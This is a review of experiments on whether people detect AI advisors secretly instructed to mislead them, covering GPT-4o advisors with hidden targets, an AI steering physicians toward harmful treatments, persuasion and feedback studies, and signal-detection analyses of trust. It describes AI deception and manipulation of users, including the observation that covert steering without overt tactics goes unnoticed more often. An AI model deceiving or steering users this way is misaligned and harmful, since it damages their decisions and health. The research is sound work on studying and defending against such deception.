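*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that deceptive advice can leave an advisor's reputation intact. Each of the 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations. Some participants considered purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop), and the others considered emotional problems (low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work).

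Each situation came with four options, one of which suited the person best. For purchases, the other three were a suspiciously cheap product that did not exist, one with needless features that pushed it over budget, and one with a low initial price but a subscription that made it cost more in the end. For emotional problems, they were avoiding the problem, venting without reflection, and blaming oneself.

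Participants rated the options, talked with an advisor for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. All the advisors ran on the language model GPT-4o and had information about the participant's personality. The researchers instructed a neutral advisor to serve the participant's interests. They gave a misaligned advisor one of the worse options as a secret target, with a scoring rule that awarded 100 points if the participant ended up preferring the target, 50 for another bad option and nothing for the best one. A third advisor had the same target and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature.

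| | Neutral advisor | Secret target | Secret target and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a worse option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a worse option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Called the advisor helpful, purchases | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Called the advisor helpful, emotional problems | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, purchases | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
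| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional problems | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

These results come from the 2025 preprint, though its abstract gives a higher figure for purchases with the neutral advisor, 35.8 per cent. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in September 2026 as *Human preferences are susceptible to covertly misaligned AI advice*. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the odds of preferring the worse option in the published version were five to eight times higher with a misaligned advisor. The difference was as large as 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

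On emotional problems, people called the advisor that had a secret target but used no manipulation tactics helpful almost exactly as often as the neutral one, although it led over three times as many people to a worse choice. In the Beta model, they would mostly have counted its advice as a success. Adding manipulation tactics did little or no further harm, but for purchases it doubled the share of people who sensed a hidden motive, so an advisor meant to keep its users would do better without the tactics.

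Nobody asked participants whether they suspected anything, so more may have had doubts than mentioned them. The purchases were also imaginary. A real shopper who ordered a fitness tracker that does not exist would find out when it failed to arrive, and would hold the lie against the advisor. But she might never notice that a simpler, cheaper tracker would have served her just as well.

Quiz takers who already knew the answers did better, so experts might too. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested 225 neurocritical care physicians on cases from their own field. Each physician made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions with AI help. The researchers secretly instructed the model to steer the physicians toward correct options in one condition and harmful ones in the other.

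The physicians made harmful decisions 2 per cent of the time with the honest version of the AI and 49 per cent with the deceptive one, and more experienced physicians had no clear advantage. The deceptive version led 190 of them to at least one harmful decision. Of these, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two of the physicians reported suspecting systematic steering. Most of them did not notice the deception, even though the AI tried to mislead them often, over repeated decisions in a field they knew well. A physician who received one lie among 20 honest recommendations would have had much less evidence of deception.

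People can also miss an advisor's influence because they mistake its suggestions for their own ideas. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a study of honest influence in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with an AI agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. For each of four choices about method, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. The specialists chose that option 86 per cent of the time. When later asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent.

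The agent in that study did not lie. But if people remember a piece of advice as their own judgment, they may also blame themselves when it turns out badly. The failure would then never count against the advisor, even though the person knows the decision was wrong.

### Answers in place of "I don't know"

A user who doesn't know an answer can guess, follow the assistant, or leave the question open. She is most likely to look for a better source when she leaves it open. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) found that access to an AI almost stops people from leaving questions open. In five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model,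 and the researchers had chosen questions that this model nearly always got wrong.

In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a repetition with prerecorded wrong answers, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The AI's answer had much the same effect when it appeared on screen without anyone asking for it.

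With no money at stake, people with the AI tried more questions than people without it, but they answered only 9.2 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. Some of them must have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average was 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

Financial incentives helped a little. In some conditions people earned ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten for a wrong one, and neither gained nor lost if they declined to answer. When a reminder of these terms appeared beside every question, people consulted the AI 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and got 16 per cent of the questions right instead of 11. They declined to answer 8 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for people who faced the same terms without an AI.

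The film answers were errors, not lies, but a reader cannot tell the difference, and a confident false answer could have the same effect either way. Someone who leaves a question open may look it up and discover that the assistant was wrong, while someone who is 76 per cent confident will probably move on. If so, the advice itself lowers the detection rate by removing the doubt that would have led people to check.

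Marcoccia and colleagues point out that they did not test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. Based on the Beta model, people probably would, since a good record gives them more reason to accept an answer. The researchers also did not record whether people who rejected the AI's answer had checked it elsewhere.

Neither this study nor the one by Sabour and colleagues followed people over a long series of decisions. Participants answered six questions in one and had three conversations in the other, with no feedback in between that could have changed their opinion of the advisor. The only hint of a trend is in the emotional scenarios, where people became somewhat more likely to switch to a worse option as they went on. This is the opposite of the decline Liu and colleagues saw over ten questions, but it could easily be due to chance.

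Even in the Beta model, such short encounters would raise the user's estimate only a little. Three apparent successes would raise it from 80 to 85 per cent, and six would raise it to 88. Most of the rise to 97 per cent would come in later months, which neither study covered.

The misleading advice in these experiments was also common, which makes it more striking that so few people objected. At a deception rate of 5 per cent, they would have had far fewer chances to notice it. But months of real use would give the consequences time to appear. The subscription that looked cheap in a ten-turn conversation would charge users every month, and some would eventually add up the total.

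## The view that experience makes people distrustful without making them discerning

Suppose the shopper does add up her subscription payments and realises that the assistant misled her. She now knows that it can mislead her, but she has learned very little about whether its next recommendation is honest. To avoid the next lie, she would need some sign that tells it apart from honest advice, and a deceptive explanation hides such signs. She can much more easily follow the assistant less in general, but then she loses good advice along with the bad.

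The loss is greatest when lies are rare. If the woman in the opening example rejects 20 more of her assistant's recommendations than before and cannot tell the good ones from the bad, she will on average reject 18 good ones, one or two mistakes and less than one lie.

### Separating discernment from willingness to follow

Signal detection theory offers a way to check whether a wary person has become more discerning. It assumes that each recommendation seems more or less sound to her, and that she follows it if it seems sound enough to pass a threshold. Honest advice tends to seem sounder than deceptive advice, but the two overlap, because some lies sound excellent and some true answers sound odd. Her discernment depends on how much sounder honest advice seems to her than deceptive advice, and her general willingness to follow advice depends on where she sets the threshold.

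If both sets of impressions form bell curves of the same width, researchers can work out both quantities from *H*, the share of honest advice she follows, and *D*, the share of deceptive advice she follows:

discernment: d′ = z(*H*) − z(*D*)

threshold: c = −[z(*H*) + z(*D*)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. A d′ of zero means that the person being advised follows lies as readily as honest advice. A negative c means that she leans towards following advice, and c rises as she grows warier.

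Suppose she gets 100 recommendations on two-option questions, 80 honest and 20 deceptive. She follows 90 per cent of the honest ones and 80 per cent of the deceptive ones. Since rejecting a deceptive recommendation leaves her with the right answer, she gets 72 + 4 = 76 questions right. After a bad experience, she follows 70 per cent of the honest recommendations and 53 per cent of the deceptive ones.

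| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Honest advice followed | 72 of 80 | 56 of 80 |
| Deceptive advice followed | 16 of 20 | about 11 of 20 |
| Right answers | 76 | about 65 |
| Discernment (d′) | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Threshold (c) | −1.06 | −0.30 |

She avoids five or six lies but gives up 16 good answers. Before the bad experience she would have done even better by following everything, with 80 right answers. She can barely tell lies from honest advice, and she gets four honest recommendations for every lie, so the best she can do is follow nearly everything. If she had learned to spot lies, and still followed 90 per cent of the honest advice but only 40 per cent of the deceptive advice, she would have had 84 right answers and a d′ of about 1.5.

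A simpler measure, the gap between how often she follows honest advice and how often she follows deceptive advice, can grow even if she gets no better at telling them apart. Here it grew from 10 percentage points to 17, which could be mistaken for learning. When someone follows almost all advice, there is little room for a gap, and raising her threshold for following advice widens it even if lies sound as convincing to her as before.

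The same caution applies to the quiz by Liu and colleagues, where the gap between Claude's persuasion rates for right and wrong answers widened from about 38 points to 48. The signal-detection measure of discernment, d′, rose only from about 1.25 to 1.4, and growing wariness alone would have produced more than half of the widening. Wariness still helped the quiz takers, because half of the arguments they heard were for wrong answers. If half of the 100 recommendations to the woman in the example had been lies, the same change in her behaviour would also have helped her, raising her score from 55 to 58 or 59.

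### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence for this view comes from Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, whose 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion* gave the behaviour its name. Its five studies used forecasting tasks, such as predicting how well MBA students would do on their course. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts, some watched a human, and others watched both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or the human's.

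The model forecast better than the human, but people who had seen its forecasts were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

Feedback should have helped these participants choose the better forecaster, but it led many of them to choose the worse one. They had to pick one forecaster for every future case, so they could not follow some forecasts and reject others. The studies show that experience can lower reliance when it should raise it, but they do not show whether the same people could have told a good forecast from a bad one.

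Irlenbusch's *Human Trust in AI* (2026) reviews economic experiments, mainly from 2020 onwards, and concludes that people have no general tendency to avoid algorithms or to defer to them. Some of the experiments found the opposite of Dietvorst's results. Filiz and colleagues found in 2021 that experience with feedback made people less averse to a forecasting algorithm, as they learned how its performance compared with the alternative. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf found in 2024 that performance feedback increased reliance on AI but rarely removed the wish for personal control. In another of Ivanova-Stenzel's studies, participants also made too little use of human agents who were clearly better than they were. Some apparent distrust of machines may therefore be reluctance to hand over a decision to anyone.

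Aversion also seems to depend on the task, and it appears most clearly when people choose an advisor. In *Robo-investment aversion*, participants chose human stock advice over a computer's in 57.3 per cent of cases, although the researchers had told them that the two performed similarly. The review *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes another study in which people preferred a human expert to an AI in finance, and even more so in healthcare.

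The aversion mostly disappears when people have the advice in front of them. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, found no aversion when participants evaluated answers to economic questions. In *People devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice*, participants rated advisors as less competent when they knew the advisors were AI, but did not rate their recommendations lower. Someone who uses an assistant every day has already chosen to consult it, so a general aversion may do little to protect her from its next lie.

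Several experiments in Irlenbusch's survey suggest that people are poor judges of an advisor's record, which matters more for this view than whether they like algorithms. Diecidue and colleagues (2026) found that people can fail to respond adequately when the accuracy rate of a machine's predictions changes. Germann and Merkle (2023) found that investors cared more about returns than about whether a human or an algorithm had produced them, but struggled to tell skill from luck, so they were slow to move to the better algorithms. Chevrier and colleagues (2024) found that people were more likely to follow poor advice from an algorithm than from a human.

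People are better at telling good advice from bad when they know something about the case itself. Wang and colleagues (2026) found that people evaluating loans could correct an algorithm's bad recommendations, especially when they had plenty of information to check them against. Their discernment came from what they knew about the loans, and someone with only past experience of the algorithm would have had less information to judge by.

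None of this settles how people respond to an advisor that lies. Irlenbusch drew partly on the standards of experimental economics, which forbid deceiving participants and so exclude most experiments with a secretly deceptive advisor.

### A run of confident errors

The betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues comes closer to deception, because the simulated system sometimes gave wrong answers with high confidence. The questions rested on invented premises, so participants could rely only on the system's confidence score and on feedback about whether its earlier answers were right. The score was normally a good guide, falling between 45 and 85 per cent for right answers and between 20 and 55 per cent for wrong ones.

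After ten answers of this kind, one group saw five wrong answers in a row with scores between 70 and 100 per cent. The remaining 45 answers were normal again. Participants who saw the run bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a control group that didn't. Their judgements of whether the system was right were correct 78 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the control group. After the run they also earned less, about 4.0 cents per answer against 5.2.

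If the 11-point difference in correct judgments covers all 60 answers, it overstates the lasting damage, because anyone who believed the five confident errors would have lost about seven points on those alone. A second experiment, which varied the length of the run of errors, shows the lasting damage more clearly because its results include a separate average for the answers after the fortieth, long after the run had ended.

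| Confident errors in a row | Average bet after answer 40 | Correct judgments after answer 40 | Total winnings from answer 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 88% | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82% | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.3¢ | 90% | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 86% | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 84% | 118¢ |

People who saw five errors eventually judged the system almost as well as the control group, which never saw it fail, but they bet about a fifth less. They remained distrustful long after the scores had become reliable again, when they no longer had a practical reason to be. No group became better at judging the system than the control group. People who saw three errors judged worse than people who saw five, though, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

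The distrust in this experiment came from errors that were close together. A single confident error did not lower bets by more than chance could explain. One error in 60 is a rate of 1.7 per cent, close to the 3 per cent deception rate in the opening example. If people react to lies as they did to these errors, an advisor that lies occasionally may cause little distrust even when its user discovers every lie, which supports the view that rare deception leaves reliance high.

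People also lost trust in the system when it had done them no harm. Another group saw five right answers in a row with confidence scores between 10 and 40 per cent. Afterwards they bet less than the control group, and their winnings fell to 4.2 cents per answer, nearly as low as after the confident errors.

To test whether distrust spread, Dhuliawala and colleagues mixed trivia with mathematics questions and made the system confidently wrong on only one of the two. Bets on that type fell by 0.94 cents, and bets on the other type by 0.53 cents. People therefore distinguished somewhat between the two subjects, but more than half of the drop carried over to questions on which the system was as reliable as before. A woman who catches her assistant lying about supplements might likewise follow less of its advice on insurance. Whether this helps her depends on whether the company also has a partner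 that sells insurance.

The researchers also trained statistical models to predict each bet. In one model, a person's average bet so far carried about twice as much weight as the confidence score on the current answer. This partly reflects cautious people betting low throughout, but it fits the idea that people bring a general level of trust to each decision and adjust it only somewhat to the particular answer.

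### An instruction to stay sceptical

Warning people in advance might teach them to question advice more selectively. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) tested this with 131 people, who sorted 216 images alone and then, in a second session, sorted them again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some participants distinguished real photographs from AI-generated ones, and others sorted abstract shapes into two types. The accuracy of the advice was about 90 per cent for the first third of the images, fell in steps to 75, 60 and 45 per cent, and returned to 90 per cent for the final third.

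All participants learned that the AI was good at the task but made some mistakes. One group also read that its errors could be obvious to humans, that intuition was a useful guide to the less obvious ones, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

In this study, d′ measures how well people sorted the images, so the benefit of the advice is the rise in d′ from the first session to the second.

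| Change in d′ with advice | Neutral instruction | Sceptical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| All advice | +0.89 | +0.85 |
| When the advice was right | +1.5 | +1.4 |
| When the advice was wrong | −0.68 | −0.64 |

People given the sceptical instruction benefited slightly less from right advice, and the instruction did not detectably protect them from wrong advice. According to the paper's abstract, the instruction worsened performance, but the overall difference is tiny, and in one of the four versions of the experiment the instruction seemed to help. It is safer to conclude that it made almost no difference. The instruction warned only of errors, and a warning about deliberate deception might have had a stronger effect.

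Participants' trust ratings fell while the AI's advice was less accurate, although the first drop in accuracy, to 75 per cent, barely changed the ratings. They did not recover when the accuracy did. Yet participants sorted the final third of the images as accurately as the first third, which suggests that they were using the advice as much as before. This is a problem for the view that distrust makes people waste good advice, because these participants distrusted the AI more and still benefited from it.

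People who trusted the AI more gained more when it was right and lost more when it was wrong. This also supports the view, because in signal detection terms it is what would happen if trusting people had a lower threshold for accepting advice, good or bad. The result is a correlation, so it cannot show that trust caused the difference.

Chatbots often display a notice that their answers may contain mistakes, which is similar to the sceptical instruction. Results for such notices are mixed. In 2024, Metzger and colleagues found that a notice shown before the conversation did not change people's attitudes to a chatbot's answers, while Bo and colleagues found that a notice that stayed visible throughout reduced over-reliance. A constant reminder may help a person look more closely at each answer if she has some way to check it, but otherwise it only gives her another reason to follow the assistant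 less.

### Distrust that leaves decisions unchanged

The view also assumes that distrustful people follow less advice, which investment experiments give some reason to doubt. In *AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making*, a project with Andreas Kappes, Musso (2023) asked participants to rate their preference for an AI or a human advisor from 0 (AI) to 100 (human). Participants then played an investment game with real incentives. In each round they chose an investment, received advice from an AI or a human, and chose again. The first experiment had 138 participants and 32 rounds, and the second had 578 participants and 26 rounds.

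Participants slightly preferred human advisors, with an average preference rating of about 57, but gave AI advice as much weight as human advice. The average weight of advice was 0.43, so they moved a little under halfway to the recommended investment. Only people with strong preferences gave noticeably more weight to the advisor they preferred. People's stated intentions for using the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preferences did.

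A preference for humans is milder than distrust, and these participants had not caught the AI in a lie. We also can't tell from their average weight of advice whether they were discerning. Still, if a mild dislike of AI has almost no effect on how people use its advice, a small loss of trust after one bad recommendation may have little effect too.

In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) gave people a more direct reason for distrust. Participants chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers said it belonged to a bank and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisors with an incentive to promote a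 fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

Some people seem to consider who provides an AI. *Advice from artificial intelligence* describes a retirement-investment study in which people's use of AI advice depended on how much they trusted the firm providing it and how expert they thought the firm was. But knowing that an advisor has a motive to mislead is different from having caught it doing so. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, participants had no earlier lies to remember, and a chatbot with a stated interest in the sale could still argue persuasively for the worse fund.

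Higher trust does not reliably change decisions either. Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after discussing it with an AI, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI advisors as more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the three groups.

Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment in which people judged whether faces were real or synthetic with guidance from an AI or a human. The researchers suggest that AI guidance may more easily mislead people who already think well of AI, so a less favourable attitude could protect people. But enthusiasts may be misled more often simply because they follow more of all the advice they get, good and bad, not because they are less discerning.

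## Whether people learn the right answer after each decision

The view that experience protects people is right only if users learn the right answer most of the time, while the view that rare deception keeps reliance high requires that they usually don't. Jones and colleagues tested how much feedback matters by running nearly the same experiment with and without it.

### The same advisors with and without feedback

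In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered the 30 questions and got 49 per cent right, about what guessing would achieve. Instinct is a poor guide to many of these questions. One asked which way a helium balloon in a car moves when the car accelerates. (It moves forwards.)

For the first four conversations, the researchers gave each student two questions she had answered correctly and two she had answered wrongly, all with confidence. The advisor, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, agreed with her on two of the four and opposed her on the other two, whether it was right every time, half the time or never. On the fifth question, where students' confidence averaged only 21 per cent, the advisor opposed her and was right about half the time. The instructions mentioned only "an advisor" who might not always be correct, and did not reveal that it was an AI or that it had a position to defend.

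The students in this experiment saw the right answer after every conversation. In the second experiment, with 128 students, the researchers didn't show the right answers. In the third, with 420 students, they randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, and dropped the advisor that was right half the time. They also made it much harder for the advisor to persuade students on the last question. They chose the question each student had been most confidently right about, with 95 per cent confidence on average, and had the advisor argue for the wrong answer.

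| Persuasion rate on the last question | Advisor had been right every time | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: feedback, student unsure | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: no feedback, student unsure | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: feedback, student sure and correct | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Experiment 3: no feedback, student sure and correct | 38% | not tested | 48% |

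With feedback, the advisor's record made a large difference to how often it persuaded people. Without feedback, an advisor that had been wrong all four times persuaded people about as often as one that had been right every time. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent in the last row could easily be due to chance.

In Experiment 1, when the student and the advisor disagreed, the always-wrong advisor's persuasion rate fell from 56 per cent in the first conversation to 35 per cent in the fourth, while the always-right advisor's rate rose from 80 to 95 per cent. In Experiment 2, the rates showed no consistent trend.

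People who received feedback could still be misled. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong advisor persuaded 61 per cent of the unsure students to switch answers, compared with about 40 per cent expected by chance. In Experiment 3, it persuaded 21 per cent to give up an answer they had been almost certain of, compared with about 3 per cent expected by chance. The second difference falls just short of statistical significance because the group had only about 50 students.

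By the last question, the students in Experiment 1 had learned from feedback roughly how much to rely on the advisor, but not which of its answers to accept. On that question, the advisor persuaded them 76 per cent of the time when it argued for the right answer and 82 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. Their accuracy was 51 per cent before the conversation and 47 per cent after it.

### A good record makes a single lie more persuasive

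One group of students in Experiment 3 came closest to having a usually honest advisor. They heard four honest answers and then one lie about something they already knew. Without feedback, 38 per cent accepted the lie, compared with 67 per cent with feedback.

Jones and colleagues do not test this comparison, but with about 50 students in each group, a gap of 29 points is unlikely to be chance. The likely reason is that feedback had confirmed that the advisor was right four times in a row, including twice when the student had been confidently wrong. She then had good grounds to doubt her own answer when the advisor disagreed with her a fifth time.

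Feedback therefore reduces the influence of an advisor that lies often and increases the influence of one that seldom lies, at least until the user learns that a particular answer was a lie. In these experiments, users learned this only after the last question, so nobody knows how much influence the advisor would then have lost. The evidence so far suggests that experience protects people when deception is frequent and feedback is prompt, but that reliance stays high when an advisor with a good record lies for the first time.

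### Bare hints and human advisors

Half of the students in Experiment 3 had no conversation and saw only a hint, a message from "the LLM Assistant" naming the supposedly correct answer. On the last question, conversation persuaded 42 per cent of students and hints alone persuaded 17 per cent. With feedback, hints from an always-right source persuaded 25 per cent, and those from an always-wrong source persuaded 6 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 19 and 16 per cent.

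On the measure that Jones and colleagues chose in advance, the advisor's record mattered about as much for hints as for conversations. They conclude that people may simply have learned whether the advisor's answer was a useful clue, without forming a relationship with it. But that measure compares odds. In percentage points, a good record raised the persuasion rate by 46 in conversation and by 19 with hints. A secondary analysis of confidence change also found a larger effect in conversation, though only barely. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an additional effect of conversation.

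In the fourth experiment, 263 adults from an online recruitment site made the decisions, and all of them received feedback. GPT-5 advised 140 of them, and other participants advised the remaining 123. The advisor was right on either all or half of the first four questions, and the last question came from the same pool of confident answers as the others.

| Persuasion rate when advisor and person disagreed | First conversation | Last, after a perfect record | Last, after a half-right record |
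|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 55% |
| Human advisor | 50% | 51% | 45% |

Only the AI gained or lost much from its record. One explanation is that the human advisors undermined their own successes by making false statements while arguing for right answers. They did this in 35 per cent of such conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-5, and one told a partner that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". People estimated that the always-right human and AI advisors had been wrong about equally often, but rated the AI more reliable (5.4 out of 7, against 4.3). Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may expect machines to behave more consistently than humans, and so treat a machine's past as a better guide to its future.

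This would fit the finding by Dietvorst and his co-authors that people lose confidence in a model faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. But even after GPT-5 had been right half the time, it persuaded people slightly more often than human advisors who had been right every time.

### Trust that starts high

People relied heavily on the advisor from the first conversation, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to distrust it at first and rely on it more as it proved reliable. The researchers conclude that people mostly lose trust in these systems rather than gain it.

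The table above slightly understates how much a good record increases persuasion. Most disagreements in the first conversation involved an advisor arguing for the truth, which is easier to accept, whereas half of those in the last conversation involved a lie. For a fairer baseline, the researchers used first conversations with the advisor that was right half the time, because its first answer was randomly true or false. GPT-5 persuaded 74 per cent in those conversations. Compared with that baseline, a perfect record raised the rate by 16 percentage points and a half-right record lowered it by 19. The rise is borderline statistically significant and depends on the choice of baseline.

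In the Beta model from earlier, a favourable first impression leads to this pattern because trust that starts high can fall much further than it can rise. A user who starts at 8/10 rises to 12/14, or 86 per cent, after four confirmed successes, but falls to 8/14, or 57 per cent, after four confirmed failures.

The same arithmetic makes the 61 per cent in Experiment 1 look more reasonable. The students' own answers to the last question were right about half the time, so a student who still gave the advisor a 57 per cent chance of being right had a small reason to follow it. She would have abandoned it after four failures only if she had started with a much lower opinion of AI or suspected a deliberate pattern.

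### When it helps that the advice is false

People might protect themselves without feedback if lies were less convincing than truths. Jones and colleagues call the difference in persuasion rates between right and wrong answers the truth advantage. To measure it, they pooled 677 disagreements from the AI conversations in which the truth of the answer was unrelated to the advisor's record. The AI persuaded people 81 per cent of the time when it was right and 71 per cent when it was wrong.

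The advantage grew with the person's initial confidence. In the study's statistical model, it was about 1 point for someone 50 per cent confident in her answer and about 17 points for someone 90 per cent confident. It grew because, over that range, the chance of persuading people who were right fell from 82 to 60 per cent, while the chance of persuading people who were wrong fell only from 83 to 77 per cent.

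Knowledge helps, but confidence is an unreliable sign of it. The students were at least 90 per cent confident in only about a fifth of their answers, and 45 per cent of those answers were wrong. The questions were deliberately tricky, so confidence may be a better guide elsewhere. People also tend to consult an assistant about things they are unsure of, where the truth had almost no advantage.

The truth advantage appeared only in conversation. Bare hints moved students towards wrong answers as readily as towards right ones, so the students must have been reacting to something in the argument. Some false answers were hard to defend. One question concerned a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. Told to argue that the jar was half full on day 5, GPT-4.5 conceded in more than half of the conversations. Across the four experiments, the models conceded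 in 8 per cent of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, and in one of 1,467 in which they defended a true one. When the conversations with concessions are left out, the overall truth advantage shrinks and falls just short of statistical significance.

Newer models may remove this protection. GPT-5 conceded in none of its 702 conversations, although the researchers had also dropped the questions that caused most of the problems. On the last question, human advisors in the same experiment persuaded people 65 per cent of the time with the truth and 33 per cent with a falsehood. GPT-5 persuaded them 78 per cent of the time with the truth and 63 per cent with a falsehood, and the difference between its two rates could be due to chance.

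A listener might also have used the advisor's tactics as a sign. Jones and colleagues had a language model label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. When the AI advisors defended a false answer, they used less mathematics, appealed less often to scientific principles, and more often began by granting that the person had a point. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading people. If the advisor's first message complimented the person, the odds of persuading her were about two and a half times as high, after allowing for how she had opened the conversation. This is a correlation, and an advisor may flatter people who already seem inclined to agree. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat better at resisting, but those who called themselves knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not.

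Students often rejected the advisor's false arguments without becoming wary of it. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, the always-right advisor won 83 per cent of its disagreements and the always-wrong one won 53 per cent, so students rejected nearly half of the false arguments without anyone telling them the answer. On the fifth question, the two advisors were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

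This is at odds with the quiz by Liu and colleagues, in which Claude lost influence after people saw through a lie. The quiz takers earned bonuses for accuracy and answered twice as many questions, many of them about facts people either know or don't. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, and someone who works out an answer about balloons may have less reason to be certain than someone who remembers the name of Darwin's ship.

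### A mistaken advisor or a deceptive one

After the last conversation, the students rated how likely it was that any false statements were honest errors and how likely it was that somebody had instructed the advisor to mislead them. Both ratings rose together as the advisor's record got worse. In Experiment 1, the always-right advisor scored 4.3 for error and 4.2 for deception on a seven-point scale, and the always-wrong advisor scored 5.7 and 5.9.

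The students had some grounds for suspicion. An advisor that knew nothing and guessed would get four two-option questions wrong only one time in 16, so four wrong answers in a row suggest something other than ignorance. But an advisor with a firm but mistaken understanding of physics could also get all four wrong, and the students could not tell which it was from learning the right answers alone.

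Without feedback, the judgments were more confused. In Experiment 2, students thought the always-wrong advisor was less likely than the half-right one to have made honest errors, but no more likely to have deceived them. In Experiment 3, students who had talked to the always-wrong advisor rated it as more deceptive, even though nobody had told them it was wrong. They still followed its advice as much as the other students followed theirs.

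The confusion matters because the two causes call for different precautions. The woman should check subjects on which the assistant's information is likely to be old if it has muddled information, and subjects on which a partner sells something if its maker has instructed it to favour that partner.

### What five conversations can establish

Each person in these experiments had five short conversations in one sitting, and the researchers measured the effect straight after each one. Over months of use, people might form a firmer habit of relying on an assistant, or they might have time to notice its failures. Participants received either immediate, authoritative feedback or none, so the experiments didn't test weaker feedback, such as a doubtful remark from a friend.

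The finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from students at one American university. The older, more varied participants in the fourth experiment all received feedback. The students also had no money at stake, which may have made them more willing to defer to the AI.

No experiment included an advisor that lied rarely over a long series. At the 3 per cent deception rate of the opening example, the first lie would come, on average, around the 33rd recommendation. By then, even a user with perfect feedback would have had a much longer run of mostly good advice than the four confirmed successes that made students in Experiment 3 so easy to mislead.

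### Learning from agreement

Older research found that people could judge an advisor without feedback, and Jones and colleagues had expected the same. Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants did so when estimating the dates of historical events, but people can tell an advisor is ignorant more easily from a wildly implausible date than from an answer of A or B.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that people use their own judgment in place of the missing answer. If a person is right more often than not, a good advisor will agree with her more often than a bad one. On two-option questions, provided that their mistakes are independent, the rate is:

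agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

A person and her advisor agree when both are right or both are wrong. If she is right 70 per cent of the time, she will agree on 62 per cent of questions with an advisor who is right 80 per cent of the time, and on 54 per cent with one who is right 60 per cent of the time. If she judges the advisors by how often they agree with her, she can tell which is better, but she will underrate both.

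She can judge the advisor even more accurately by giving more weight to the questions she is sure of. If she is 80 per cent sure of an answer and the advisor disagrees, she should give the advisor a 20 per cent chance of being right. If she is only 55 per cent sure, she learns almost nothing from the disagreement. She can even discover this way that an advisor is better than she is, because a good advisor will agree with her most often when she is most likely to be right.

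Pescetelli and Yeung showed 46 people two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and asked which held more. Four simulated advisors, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, then gave their opinions. Two were right 80 per cent of the time and two 60 per cent. In each pair, one advisor was always right when she said she was sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to her accuracy. Each person made 500 judgments and heard from each advisor 100 times. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

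People with and without feedback both relied more on advisors who were more accurate, and on those whose confidence was a better guide to their accuracy. The study detected no difference between the groups, but with only 23 people in each, it could have missed a moderate one. The group without feedback also tended to give these advisors higher trust ratings, though this result narrowly missed significance when that group was analysed alone.

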